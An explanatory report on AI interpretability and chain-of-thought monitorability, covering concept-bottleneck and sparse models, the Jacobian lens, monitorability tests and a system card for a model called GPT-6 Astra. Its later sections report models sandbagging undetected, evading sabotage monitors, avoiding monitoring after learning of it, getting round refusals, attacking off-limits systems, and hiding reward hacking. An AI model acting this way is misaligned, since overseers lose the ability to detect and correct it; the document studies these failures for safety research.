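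Kenny and Shah started from BERT, a 2018 language model better suited to classifying text than writing it, and chose eight concepts, such as whether the insured driver had taken defensive action. Two outside firms marked passages that expressed these concepts in 2,000 accounts. For each concept, they averaged BERT's internal representations of the marked passages to get a typical example. Their model compares every sentence of a new account with each typical example and keeps the score of the best match for each concept. It then multiplies the eight scores by a set of weights. An industry expert fixed the sign of every weight, so evidence that the insured driver was at fault can only count towards "liable".

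Accuracy fell from 68.68% to 60.75% on the accident accounts and from 84.16% to 77.41% in a second test on beer reviews, an average loss of 7.34 percentage points. Guessing among three equally common outcomes would be right 33% of the time, so on the accident accounts the model lost more than a fifth of its advantage over guessing.

Those figures come from the version that recognised the concepts best, which represented each sentence separately. Another version let BERT read the whole text before it scored the sentences. With human concepts, this version lost only 2.4 points on the accident accounts and beat the unconstrained model by 0.9 on the beer reviews. (The paper's text attributes the beer result to a model without human labels, but its results table lists it under models with human labels.) But its top-scoring concept matched the human label only about 20% of the time, compared with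 about 45% for the first version. Leakage probably explains much of this, since each sentence's representation also held information from the rest of the text. A developer can report a small loss of accuracy for a "concept-based" model even when its concept names mean little.

The human labels were uncertain, so no model could be expected to match them perfectly. The two firms agreed on both the concept and the exact wording only 2.65% of the time, and on the concept with overlapping wording 61.2% of the time.

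Kenny and Shah then gave eight of the insurer's claims adjusters eight accounts each, with the model's verdict and the most relevant sentence highlighted in half of the accounts. The adjusters took 110 seconds per account with this help and 123 without it. Five were faster with it and three were slower. The difference is well within the margin of error, so it is weak evidence of a benefit. The statistically significant result they reported comes from comparing the adjusters who sped up with those who slowed down, and those two groups would differ even if the help had no effect. The study also can't show whether any benefit came from the model's readability, because no adjuster got a verdict from an opaque model.

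### Steerling-8B

Kenny and Shah's model chooses among two or three labels, but Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, has put a concept bottleneck into a general language model with 8 billion parameters. The company announced the model's release in February in *Steerling-8B* (2026) and describes the method at length in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

To label text by concept, Guide Labs first used software to extract hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merge them into about 33,000 concepts. These include broad topics such as politics, narrow ones such as ranked-choice ballot counting, and matters of style such as sarcasm. The company then trained a separate model to apply the labels, which annotated more than a trillion tokens.

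Steerling is a diffusion model, which learns by filling in hidden tokens. After its last ordinary layer, a concept module divides the internal representation into three parts: the 33,000 known concepts, about 100,000 "discovered" concepts that the model learns without labels, and a residual for whatever is left. Only a linear step follows, so each possible token's score is an exact sum of contributions from the concepts and the residual. In an invented example, the word "dose" might score 4.4, with +3.1 from "medicine", +0.9 from "clinical tone", −0.2 from "sports" and +0.6 from the residual. A user can therefore predict that switching off "medicine" will lower the score to 1.3.

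According to Guide Labs, over 84% of the contribution to each token comes through the concept module, and removing the residual makes little difference on several standard tests. That share includes the discovered concepts, which nobody named beforehand, so the share from the 33,000 labelled concepts is smaller.

The design also leaves most of the network as hard to read as before, because the concept module holds only about 4% of the parameters and comes after all the ordinary layers. A user can see that "medicine" raised the score of "dose", but can't see how the earlier layers determined that "medicine" was relevant, or what else they computed. An overseer worried about hidden planning would most need to understand that other 96%. Guide Labs acknowledges that its guarantee covers particular questions about an output and does not make the whole model understandable.

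The company trained Steerling on 1.35 trillion tokens and reports that it performs close to models trained on 2 to 7 times more data. It beats LLaMA 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, two open models from 2023, on an average of seven tests. In the longer report, it scores within about 10% of the average for models that used 2 to 16 times more compute. By the usual rule of thumb, training Steerling took about 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 1.35 × 10¹² ≈ 6.5 × 10²² FLOP. That is roughly a hundredth of the compute needed to train a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, and far less than the leading developers use.

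Guide Labs trained small models with amounts of compute that varied more than a thousandfold, in two designs, each with and without the concept module. It reports that the module reduces performance by a small, fixed amount at every scale, and that the models become easier to interpret as they grow. For example, larger models predict the concept labels more accurately, and more of each prediction passes through the concepts. Curves fitted to the small models' results predicted Steerling's error to within 0.11 on the logarithmic scale, or about 12% in perplexity.

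The fixed overhead is plausible because the module is a small addition to an otherwise normal network. The claim about interpretability depends more on the choice of measure. A larger model is better at recognising what a text is about, so it will also be better at predicting topic labels. That improvement doesn't show whether people can foresee more of what the larger model will do.

All these figures come from the company that makes the model. It has released the weights, so outsiders can check the test scores and the sums. Checking the scaling claim would take much more work, because they would have to retrain the whole series of models.

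### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI researchers tried to make a model's entire calculation readable. In an ordinary network, each unit connects to thousands of others and takes part in many unrelated jobs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and set most of the connection weights to zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network. They kept nearly all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until about one in a thousand was left in the sparsest models.

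To see whether this helped, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model has to choose between two possible next tokens. In one, the model must close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units, which they call a circuit, that could do the task with every other unit frozen at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Deleting the circuit while keeping the rest of the model badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

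The quotation-mark circuit has 12 units and 9 connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and a later part of the network finds the mark and copies its type to the end. By contrast, circuits that researchers built from features of ordinary models had thousands of units and hundreds of thousands of connections.

Understanding another circuit revealed a fault that the 20 tasks would not have shown. This circuit determines whether a list in Python needs one closing bracket or two. The model detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list within a list. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list too early. The model made this error, as did ordinary models of similar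 ability.

The work was slow, however. Each of the three circuits the researchers studied in detail took one person about a day, and they chose those three because they looked simple.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, ran a stricter test on one of OpenAI's sparse models, asking whether single weights have a describable purpose across all kinds of input, without choosing a task first. Their software removes one weight, finds where in a text the model's predictions change most, and has a language model write short rules describing those places. If a rule is good, restoring the weight only where the rule applies should remove most of the added error, and restoring it everywhere else should remove very little. For instance, if removing a weight raises the error by 10 units, and restoring it removes 9 of them where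 the rule applies and 1 elsewhere, the rule scores 0.9. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half the text.

| Model | Weights with a passing rule, same text | New text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI sparse model (Python) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (short stories) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model, same design | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
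| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two models by the researcher Drori, because they differ only in sparsity. The sparse one has about six times as many reliably describable weights as the other. The table also shows that lenient tests can mislead. One in eight of Pythia's weights appears to have a describable purpose, but almost all of the rules describing those weights fail when tested on new text.

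Even in OpenAI's model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no rule that passed the test. The share with a passing rule rose to about a quarter among the weights that mattered most to the model's predictions. The test covers only some of the layers, and a rule shows when a weight matters without explaining what the weight does.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than ordinary models of equal ability, both to train and to run. Computer chips are built to multiply full blocks of numbers, so they gain little when most of those numbers are zeros scattered at random. Better software and training methods could narrow the gap, but the researchers do not expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones, and they consider it infeasible to train an interpretable frontier model this way. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens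 of millions of nonzero weights.

The researchers would like to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A sparse equivalent would need between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about as much as developers have recently used to train some of their largest models.

The strategy's two goals, transparency and limited compute, conflict here. Under a compute cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer who chose weight sparsity would get a model about as good as an ordinary one trained with 10²² to 10²³ FLOP. Steerling's concept module needs much less extra compute, but it also makes far less of the model readable.

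Gao and colleagues suggest a compromise, which is to use a sparse model to help understand an ordinary one. They trained a sparse model together with a set of "bridges" that convert the internal values of one model into those of the other. When they altered the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A second example, about colons at the ends of lines, worked less well. The ordinary model had only four layers, but the researchers hope to apply the method to narrow but important behaviour in larger models, such as deception.

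### Decoding ordinary models

Most research on internals takes a finished model as it is. For several years the leading tool was the sparse autoencoder. It rests on the idea that a network stores many more concepts than it has units, by representing each concept as a pattern across many units and letting the patterns overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the model's internal values as a sum of a few patterns from a very large collection:

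internal values ≈ strength₁ × pattern₁ + strength₂ × pattern₂ + …

Researchers then name each pattern by looking at the texts in which it is strong. In 2024, Anthropic found patterns in one of its Claude models for the Golden Gate Bridge, emotional states and behaviour relevant to safety. When its researchers strengthened the bridge pattern, the model brought up the bridge in almost every conversation.

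The results have been disappointing in other ways. In 2024, OpenAI built a sparse autoencoder with 16 million patterns for GPT-4. When its researchers replaced the model's internal values with ones rebuilt from these patterns, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the compute, so the patterns missed much of what made GPT-4 good. In 2025, a team at Google DeepMind tried to use the patterns to detect harmful requests, but a much simpler method, a linear classifier trained directly on the internal values, did better. The team then moved effort away from sparse autoencoders.

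Guide Labs also notes that sparse autoencoders that start from different random numbers find different patterns in the same model. It cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which partly random autoencoders matched fully trained ones on some of the standard tests. Guide Labs offers a rival approach, so it has an interest in such findings, but its objection is serious. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct the model's internal values, and nothing in its training ensures that the model uses the patterns the autoencoder finds. Simple classifiers have the same weakness, since they can detect information that is present in a network but doesn't affect its answers.

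A newer method from Anthropic, the Jacobian lens, identifies words that a model's internal state makes it more likely to say, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Using a thousand texts, they calculated, for each layer, how a tiny change in the internal values at one position would alter the final layer's values at that position and all later ones. They averaged the results into a single table of numbers for each layer, known in mathematics as a Jacobian. Multiplying the current internal values by this table, and then applying the model's normal output step, gives a ranked list of words. Averaging picks out what a state tends to make the model say in general, rather than in one particular text.

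Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction in the model's internal values for the ant direction and changed nothing else, the answer changed to 6.

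They repeated this with 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate step. Exchanging the intermediate concept produced the expected new answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. It worked in earlier layers than exchanging the answer did, as one would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then recalls how many legs it has. This is evidence against the possible objection that the spider direction just contains some of the number 8.

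The words that the lens can show account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal activity at any layer, but they have a disproportionate effect on its reasoning. In a test on 90 questions, the researchers measured, without using the lens, how the model represents each intermediate concept, and split each representation into the part that the lens can read and the rest. Swapping the readable part changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the rest changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also prevented the change from spreading into the readable part.

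Other abilities hardly depend on the readable part. The researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal values. When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, and it could still detect an inserted French sentence. An overseer using the lens would therefore see some of the deliberate steps in the model's reasoning but could miss anything it does by habit, and nobody can say in advance which harmful acts would be deliberate and which habitual.

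For safety, the most interesting results concern reasoning that the model does not write down. When researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, it copied the sentence, and the lens showed "nine" and then "seven". In some safety tests the lens showed "fake" or "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised that it was being tested. When the researchers suppressed those words, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it had not before. In two models trained to misbehave, the lens showed words such as "bias", "secretly" and "trick". These demonstrations are impressive, but a few known cases cannot establish how often the lens would miss a hidden plan or raise a false alarm.

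A model also has some influence over what the lens shows. A topic appeared most often when the researchers told the model to concentrate on it, much less often when they told it to ignore it, and least often when they gave no instruction. Training can also change what appears. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it to ask for its thoughts. Words such as "honest" then appeared in the lens even when nobody interrupted, and the model behaved better. This is encouraging for developers who want to improve a model, but it means that training a model's output can change what an overseer sees inside it.

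The lens also has technical limits. It shows only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the work. Dehaene and Naccache, who wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), discussed it with one of the researchers while the report was still being revised, partly in response to their questions. Such comments are useful scrutiny but do not replace independent replication. Lens results for open models are available online, so other researchers can attempt a replication.

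### The distance to a readable agent

None of these experiments has produced a frontier-scale agent that is interpretable by design. The sparse models choose between two Python tokens. Steerling writes general text, but the released version is a base model that lacks the further training that would make it a capable agent. The Jacobian lens works on models that can act as agents, but Anthropic built those models in the ordinary way, and the lens shows only part of what they do. Gao, Meng and colleagues surveyed readable designs and found that developers have tested most of them only at small or moderate scale, and that researchers still have no agreed way to measure interpretability.

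Agents would also produce far more to read. Steerling's concept module has about 133,000 concepts, each of which can contribute to every token. An agent that wrote 100,000 tokens during a job would generate about 13 billion contributions. Most would be close to zero, but the rest would still be too many for a person to search, so developers would need software to do it. That software would probably be another language model, and people would need a reason to trust its reports.

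A model can take only a limited number of steps per forward pass, so an agent has to write down some of any long plan. An overseer can read that text without first solving the problems described here. Researchers can measure how much a frontier model can do before it needs to write anything.

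## Measurements of how readable frontier models' reasoning is

In July 2025, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations urged AI developers to protect their ability to read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes as it reasons. Their paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), proposed that a separate automated monitor read each chain of thought and flag signs that the model intends to misbehave. The developer could then block the model's action, replace it with a safer one or investigate.

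### Why researchers called readable reasoning fragile

The proposal relies partly on necessity, because a model can't complete a long enough series of steps without writing some of them down. It also relies on propensity, a model's tendency to reason in writing even when it doesn't need to. Propensity is weaker protection because training can change it, and a model that has information about the monitor might suppress it.

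Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, so a model has little direct incentive to make its reasoning look good. Korbak and colleagues noted that misbehaving models often wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" before acting.

They described four ways developers could lose this advantage. With much more reinforcement learning, the text might drift away from normal language, because the reward doesn't depend on whether anyone can follow it. Developers might grade the reasoning itself, for example to make it shorter or less offensive, and so teach models to write whatever the grader likes. Training a model to give attractive answers might also change its reasoning, since the same weights produce both. Finally, a new architecture might let models do long calculations without writing anything down.

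Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train or release. They thought a small loss of readability might be justified if supervising the reasoning made a model much safer. They also warned that innocent-looking reasoning is not strong evidence of safety on a task that the model can do without writing out its reasoning.

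In an April 2025 experiment, Anthropic's researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions and checked whether their written reasoning mentioned the hint when it changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), in the Brazilian business magazine Exame. These figures may understate how informative the reasoning was, because a hint can affect the written steps without being mentioned. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later found that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed this test passed others.

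### How OpenAI scores monitorability

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced 13 tests that together use 24 environments. Each test measures how well a monitor can predict some property of an agent's behaviour, so a better monitor can raise the score.

The tests are of three kinds:

- In an intervention test, researchers change something in the model's situation, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to work out whether the change affected the answer.
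- In a process test, the model solves a problem that has only a few valid solutions, which human experts have listed. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In an outcome-property test, researchers can check some property of the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The monitor has to predict that property from the model's reasoning or actions.

OpenAI combines the results into a score called g-mean², the share of true cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, because it clears nothing, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. OpenAI's *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the test data and the scoring code, which makes it easier for outsiders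 to repeat the measurements on models whose reasoning they can see.

In the first results, monitors did much better in almost every setting when they read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose at first and then changed little, but noted that two runs could not rule out a decline with much more training. In one test, however, monitors had great difficulty telling from the reasoning when a model was adjusting its moral judgements to please the user.

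Monitors also did better when researchers asked the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had meaningfully used a hint. Most of the improvement came from the reasoning the model wrote before answering them. A developer can therefore investigate suspicious cases with follow-up questions instead of having the model reason longer on every request.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a less resource-intensive method, in which a language model grades each chain of thought for legibility (whether a person could understand the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). The grader can detect a missing step in an argument, but when the written argument is complete and plausible, it may not detect that something else determined the answer.

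### The monitorability tax

Larger models can do more work in each forward pass, so they may need to write out less of their reasoning. To test how much this matters, OpenAI pretrained a series of models using amounts of compute that spanned a hundredfold range, trained each on the same reinforcement learning tasks, and compared them at equal ability. In general, a small model that reasoned at length could match a large model that reasoned briefly, and the small model's reasoning was easier to monitor.

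The drawback is that the small model has to run for longer, which takes more compute. OpenAI calls this a "monitorability tax", and also uses the term for a small loss of capability. If a developer spends a given amount of extra compute on longer reasoning by a smaller model instead of by the large one, the system will be easier to monitor but slightly less capable.

The computation required depends on the models and the task. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters can answer a question in 1,000 tokens, while one with 20 billion needs 10,000. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the large model uses 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP and the small one uses 4 × 10¹⁴. A monitor with 20 billion parameters would add 0.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to read the large model's text and 4 × 10¹⁴ to read the small model's, bringing the small model's total to more than three times the large one's. Users may also have to wait longer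 for the small model's answer.

OpenAI trained each model in the series only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend. The tests of ability covered mathematics, science and coding, so the tax might be higher or lower for other work. But the result gives developers a practical way to gain some readability by accepting the tax, without redesigning the model.

### How well models could control their reasoning in March 2026

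OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* summarises CoT-Control, a test of chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability that OpenAI and researchers at three universities published in March 2026. The test pairs more than 13,000 problems with instructions about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid a certain word. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

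The researchers tested 13 models and found that none could do this reliably. Models often kept breaking the instruction even after detecting that they were doing so. According to OpenAI, scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4% for "current" frontier models. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a top score of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both figures may be right, because that model was about a year old by then and OpenAI may not have counted it as current. Most models scored below 10%, and OpenAI's newest, GPT-5.4 Thinking, controlled only 0.3% of its chains of thought at a length of 10,000 characters. According to The Decoder, the models were far better at following similar instructions in their final answers, scoring 37.8% to 69.3%.

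Telling models they were being monitored raised their controllability scores only slightly. Larger open models scored somewhat higher than small ones, and longer reasoning lowered the score. Reinforcement learning also seemed to lower it, since one small open model's score fell more than tenfold as it trained on mathematics. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but admitted that nobody understood why it was low or whether it would stay low.

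### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

Six months later, in September, OpenAI released its new flagship model with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests and reports much higher scores. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra controlled 60.9% as instructed, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. The increase appeared in all three sets of questions and for all eight types of instruction.

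A fairly small improvement in reliability can raise a score like this a lot, because one slip anywhere in the text counts as a failure. Suppose a chain of thought has 50 sentences and a model has the same chance of following the instruction in each. To get all 50 right 1.7% of the time, it needs about a 92% chance of success per sentence. A score of 16.1% needs about 96%, and 60.9% needs about 99%. Real slips are not independent, so these figures are rough, but they show how scores can stay near zero for several generations of models and then rise quickly. They also show why OpenAI compares models at equal lengths.

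OpenAI also found that Astra could do a much larger set of tasks than earlier models when prevented from writing out a chain of thought. These included problems that require an immediate number, so the model can't do its working in the answer. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, suggest that the length of task Astra can do this way, measured by how long a person would take, may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI had no plans to let customers switch reasoning off, but a model with this ability has less need to write its reasoning down even when reasoning is on.

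Monitorability also fell on the December tests. Monitors that read only the chain of thought and monitors that saw everything both did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths. Much of the gap came from Astra's shorter reasoning, which more often left out the evidence a monitor needed, and the gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought. But in two environments, one about destructive actions and one about health questions, Astra was harder to monitor even at greater lengths. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol. In one environment this was because Astra hid its misbehaviour less skilfully, and in another because it more openly acknowledged what had influenced its answers.

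OpenAI also instructed Astra to misbehave without the monitors noticing. Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught, even by monitors built to detect this. It also evaded OpenAI's internal monitors in some sabotage tasks, though a sensitive monitor with access to all of its reasoning and actions caught nearly every successful sabotage. In some cases, merely having information about the monitor led Astra to try to avoid monitoring, which had not happened with Sol.

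The researchers found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning needed for a task in unrelated text. OpenAI infers that the risk may be mostly limited to harmful tasks that the model can do without a chain of thought. This fits the argument from necessity, but it is less reassuring now that the range of such tasks has grown so much.

### Whether better behaviour makes up for it

OpenAI released Astra partly because it behaved better than its predecessor in most of the company's other tests. The table shows some of the results, with controllability for comparison.

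| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of thought controlled as instructed, 750–1,250 tokens | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get round a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Attacked an off-limits service during very hard security tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
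| Reasoning in those tasks that showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

OpenAI built the tests on warnings and refusals after Astra finished training, so Astra could not have been trained on them. The security-task result is also hard to dismiss, because the researchers checked what the model did as well as what it wrote.

The count of serious flags is weaker evidence because OpenAI identified misbehaviour in those tasks by judging the chain of thought. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, the same judge might flag Astra less often even if it behaved no better. Some of the improvement is probably real, given the other tests, but the count can't show how much.

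Astra also recognised tests more often. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. If models stop writing down such suspicions, researchers will find it harder to know when to discount a good result.

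In one of AISI's simulations, Astra attacked computers outside the scope of a difficult security exercise in 60 of 499 runs. This fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet. Astra often discussed the scope of the exercise in its reasoning before it acted, so the reasoning was informative in the runs where it behaved badly. Astra also often wrote that the environment might be simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this affected what Astra did.

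The online essay *Astra is hard to monitor* praises OpenAI's openness about these results but argues that the company seems to play down how much monitorability it has lost. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) compares safety and monitorability to a seesaw, with models perhaps becoming safer as they become harder to monitor. The comparison is only partly useful, because much of the evidence that models are safer depends on reading their reasoning. OpenAI said it would not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it found new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations.

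### Possible causes

The causes are still uncertain, but OpenAI has considered some of those that Korbak and colleagues warned about. It is "fairly confident" that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning by grading it. OpenAI had accidentally graded reasoning while training some earlier models, including GPT-5.4 Instant. It found no clear loss of monitorability in them, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the accident would otherwise have caused.

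OpenAI is also "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain the rise in controllability. The press has reported that Astra loops its layers, but this is unconfirmed. If it is true, the extra depth could help Astra do more reasoning without writing it out. OpenAI's assurance about controllability does not cover that possibility.

In November 2026, OpenAI's researchers published a study of their models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, they found that newer models can increasingly solve hard problems without a detailed record of intermediate steps. They attributed the loss of transparency to architectural choices, training methods and attempts to save compute, as well as to the models' growing ability. This explanation doesn't necessarily contradict the system card, because architecture could affect how much a model needs to write without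 affecting how well it controls what it writes.

Growing ability probably matters because of how models learn to predict text. During pretraining, a model must predict each token in one forward pass. If a web page shows a sum followed by its answer, with no working, a model that assigns the correct token a probability of one in a thousand adds 6.9 to the total from which perplexity is calculated. A model that assigns it a probability of one half adds only 0.7. Training for lower perplexity therefore rewards a model for working out answers silently, which is why some proposals would cap how well a model may predict text. However, perplexity is only loosely connected to silent reasoning, because most tokens need no such calculation. A model can also lower its perplexity by learning more facts or a better sense of style, without getting better at silent reasoning.

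Reinforcement learning seems to have had opposite effects in different models. In March, it greatly reduced a small model's controllability, but Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had not seen in earlier models. Differences between the two cases could explain this. The small model trained only on mathematics and needed its written steps to get the right answers, so training did little to reward following other instructions about the text. A much stronger model may learn to solve some of the same problems internally, which would let it change what it writes without getting the answer wrong. OpenAI found that Astra's controllability rose along with what it could do without a chain of thought, but this correlation doesn't show which caused the other, and OpenAI was still looking for the cause when it released Astra.

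Pressure to save compute may also make reasoning less readable. If training favours short reasoning, it rewards a model for leaving out any step it can do without writing it down. Inc. Russia notes that longer reasoning can considerably increase costs and delays for a company that handles millions of requests. Developers who don't accept this "monitorability tax" could therefore make their models' reasoning less readable without intending to.

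Controllability and the ability to work without a chain of thought don't directly measure the danger. A model that writes in capital letters on request would not necessarily conceal a plan. According to Inc. Russia, models with more control over their reasoning were not always better at evading monitors in OpenAI's tests, so the researchers treat such measures as indirect signs of risk. Low scores were good evidence that a model would struggle to disguise its reasoning. A model with a high score may be able to disguise it, but the score doesn't show that the model will try.

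### When a monitor does worse with more to read

Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at AISI had expected oversight to become harder. For *Loss of Oversight*, they interviewed 25 experts about how AI systems might become more difficult to audit, monitor and investigate. In a personal comment on the report, Taylor called oversight at the time "pretty decent", because people could usually catch models that deliberately did bad things. He added that conditions might have been unusually favourable, and that growing ability to subvert oversight was the main threat.

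In a later AISI simulation, a monitor missed more violations when it could read the model's reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model, examined records of GPT-6 Astra breaking rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought, according to Exame. OpenAI had found the opposite in December 2025, when reading the reasoning helped in almost every setting.

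The monitor may have done worse because the reasoning gave it a plausible explanation for actions it would otherwise have flagged. AISI also raised the possibility that models from the same family share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning, which AISI said made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Exame notes that OpenAI's account omits how many records the comparison covered and why the monitor did worse, so the exact figures should be treated with caution.

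A chain of thought can give a monitor evidence, but the monitor can also accept it as an excuse for a suspicious action. Developers could have one monitor judge the actions alone and another judge the reasoning, and investigate if either raises an alarm. This would keep reassuring reasoning from overriding an alarm about an action, though it would probably produce more false alarms.

### Training models to be easier to monitor

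All of the measurements so far treat readability as a by-product of training. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained for it directly in a separate stage. They rewarded the model for reasoning that reveals what its answer will be. The more obvious method, rewarding the model whenever a monitor judges it correctly, needs examples of the behaviour the monitor should catch and gives the model a particular monitor that it can learn to evade.

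For each question, the model writes several chains of thought with their answers. The reward for one answer *o*, with its own reasoning *z*, is

reward = (1 / length of *o*) × [log *P*(*o* given *z*) − log (average of *P*(*o*) over all the chains of thought)]

Suppose there are four chains of thought for the same question, and the answer is one token. The model assigns the answer a probability of 0.8 given the reasoning that produced it, and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 given the other three chains. The average of the four is 0.25, so the reward is log(0.8 / 0.25), or about 1.16. If the reasoning were empty phrases that made no difference to the answer, all four probabilities would be equal and the reward would be zero.

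The training method also caps the highest rewards in each group, so the model has to improve its least informative reasoning and gains nothing from making already clear reasoning clearer. It also penalises the model for changing which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning. Without this penalty, the model could earn the reward by inventing a private code that predicted its answers perfectly but that no one else could understand.

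Anwar and colleagues first tried to repair three models whose reasoning had become less informative. One was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, which they had trained to write shorter chains of thought. A language model graded the results on a scale from 0 to 4. On difficult science questions, shortening had lowered the average score from 3.79 to 3.48. The repair training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the reduction. The researchers found no meaningful change in controllability on the science questions after accounting for length.

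The second was a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and hide it from a monitor. It cheated 86.3% of the time, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. After the new training, it cheated 26.6% of the time and the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating, with false alarms on 3.9% of honest attempts. Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all attempts to about 17%. Most of this drop came from the model cheating less often, since the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating. When the model was trained without the penalty on changed answers, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating but raised false alarms on about a fifth of honest attempts.

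The third model worked in simulated customer service and had learned to deny that products had defects. Its reasoning had become less revealing after it read documents about a monitor. The training reduced its denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of the relevant cases, and the share of denials that the monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

The method also helped a model that nobody had deliberately damaged. On three sets of harmful requests, two monitors predicted from the model's reasoning whether its response would be safe. With the method, their accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, rose by 3 to 11 percentage points. Unsafe responses became less common on two of the sets and stayed about as common on the third.

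In some of these experiments the model also wrote much more. In a test of moral judgements, its chains of thought grew from about 33 sentences to 61, and a smaller proportion of the text affected the answer. The monitorability tax applies here too, because generating the extra tokens and having a monitor read them both cost money.

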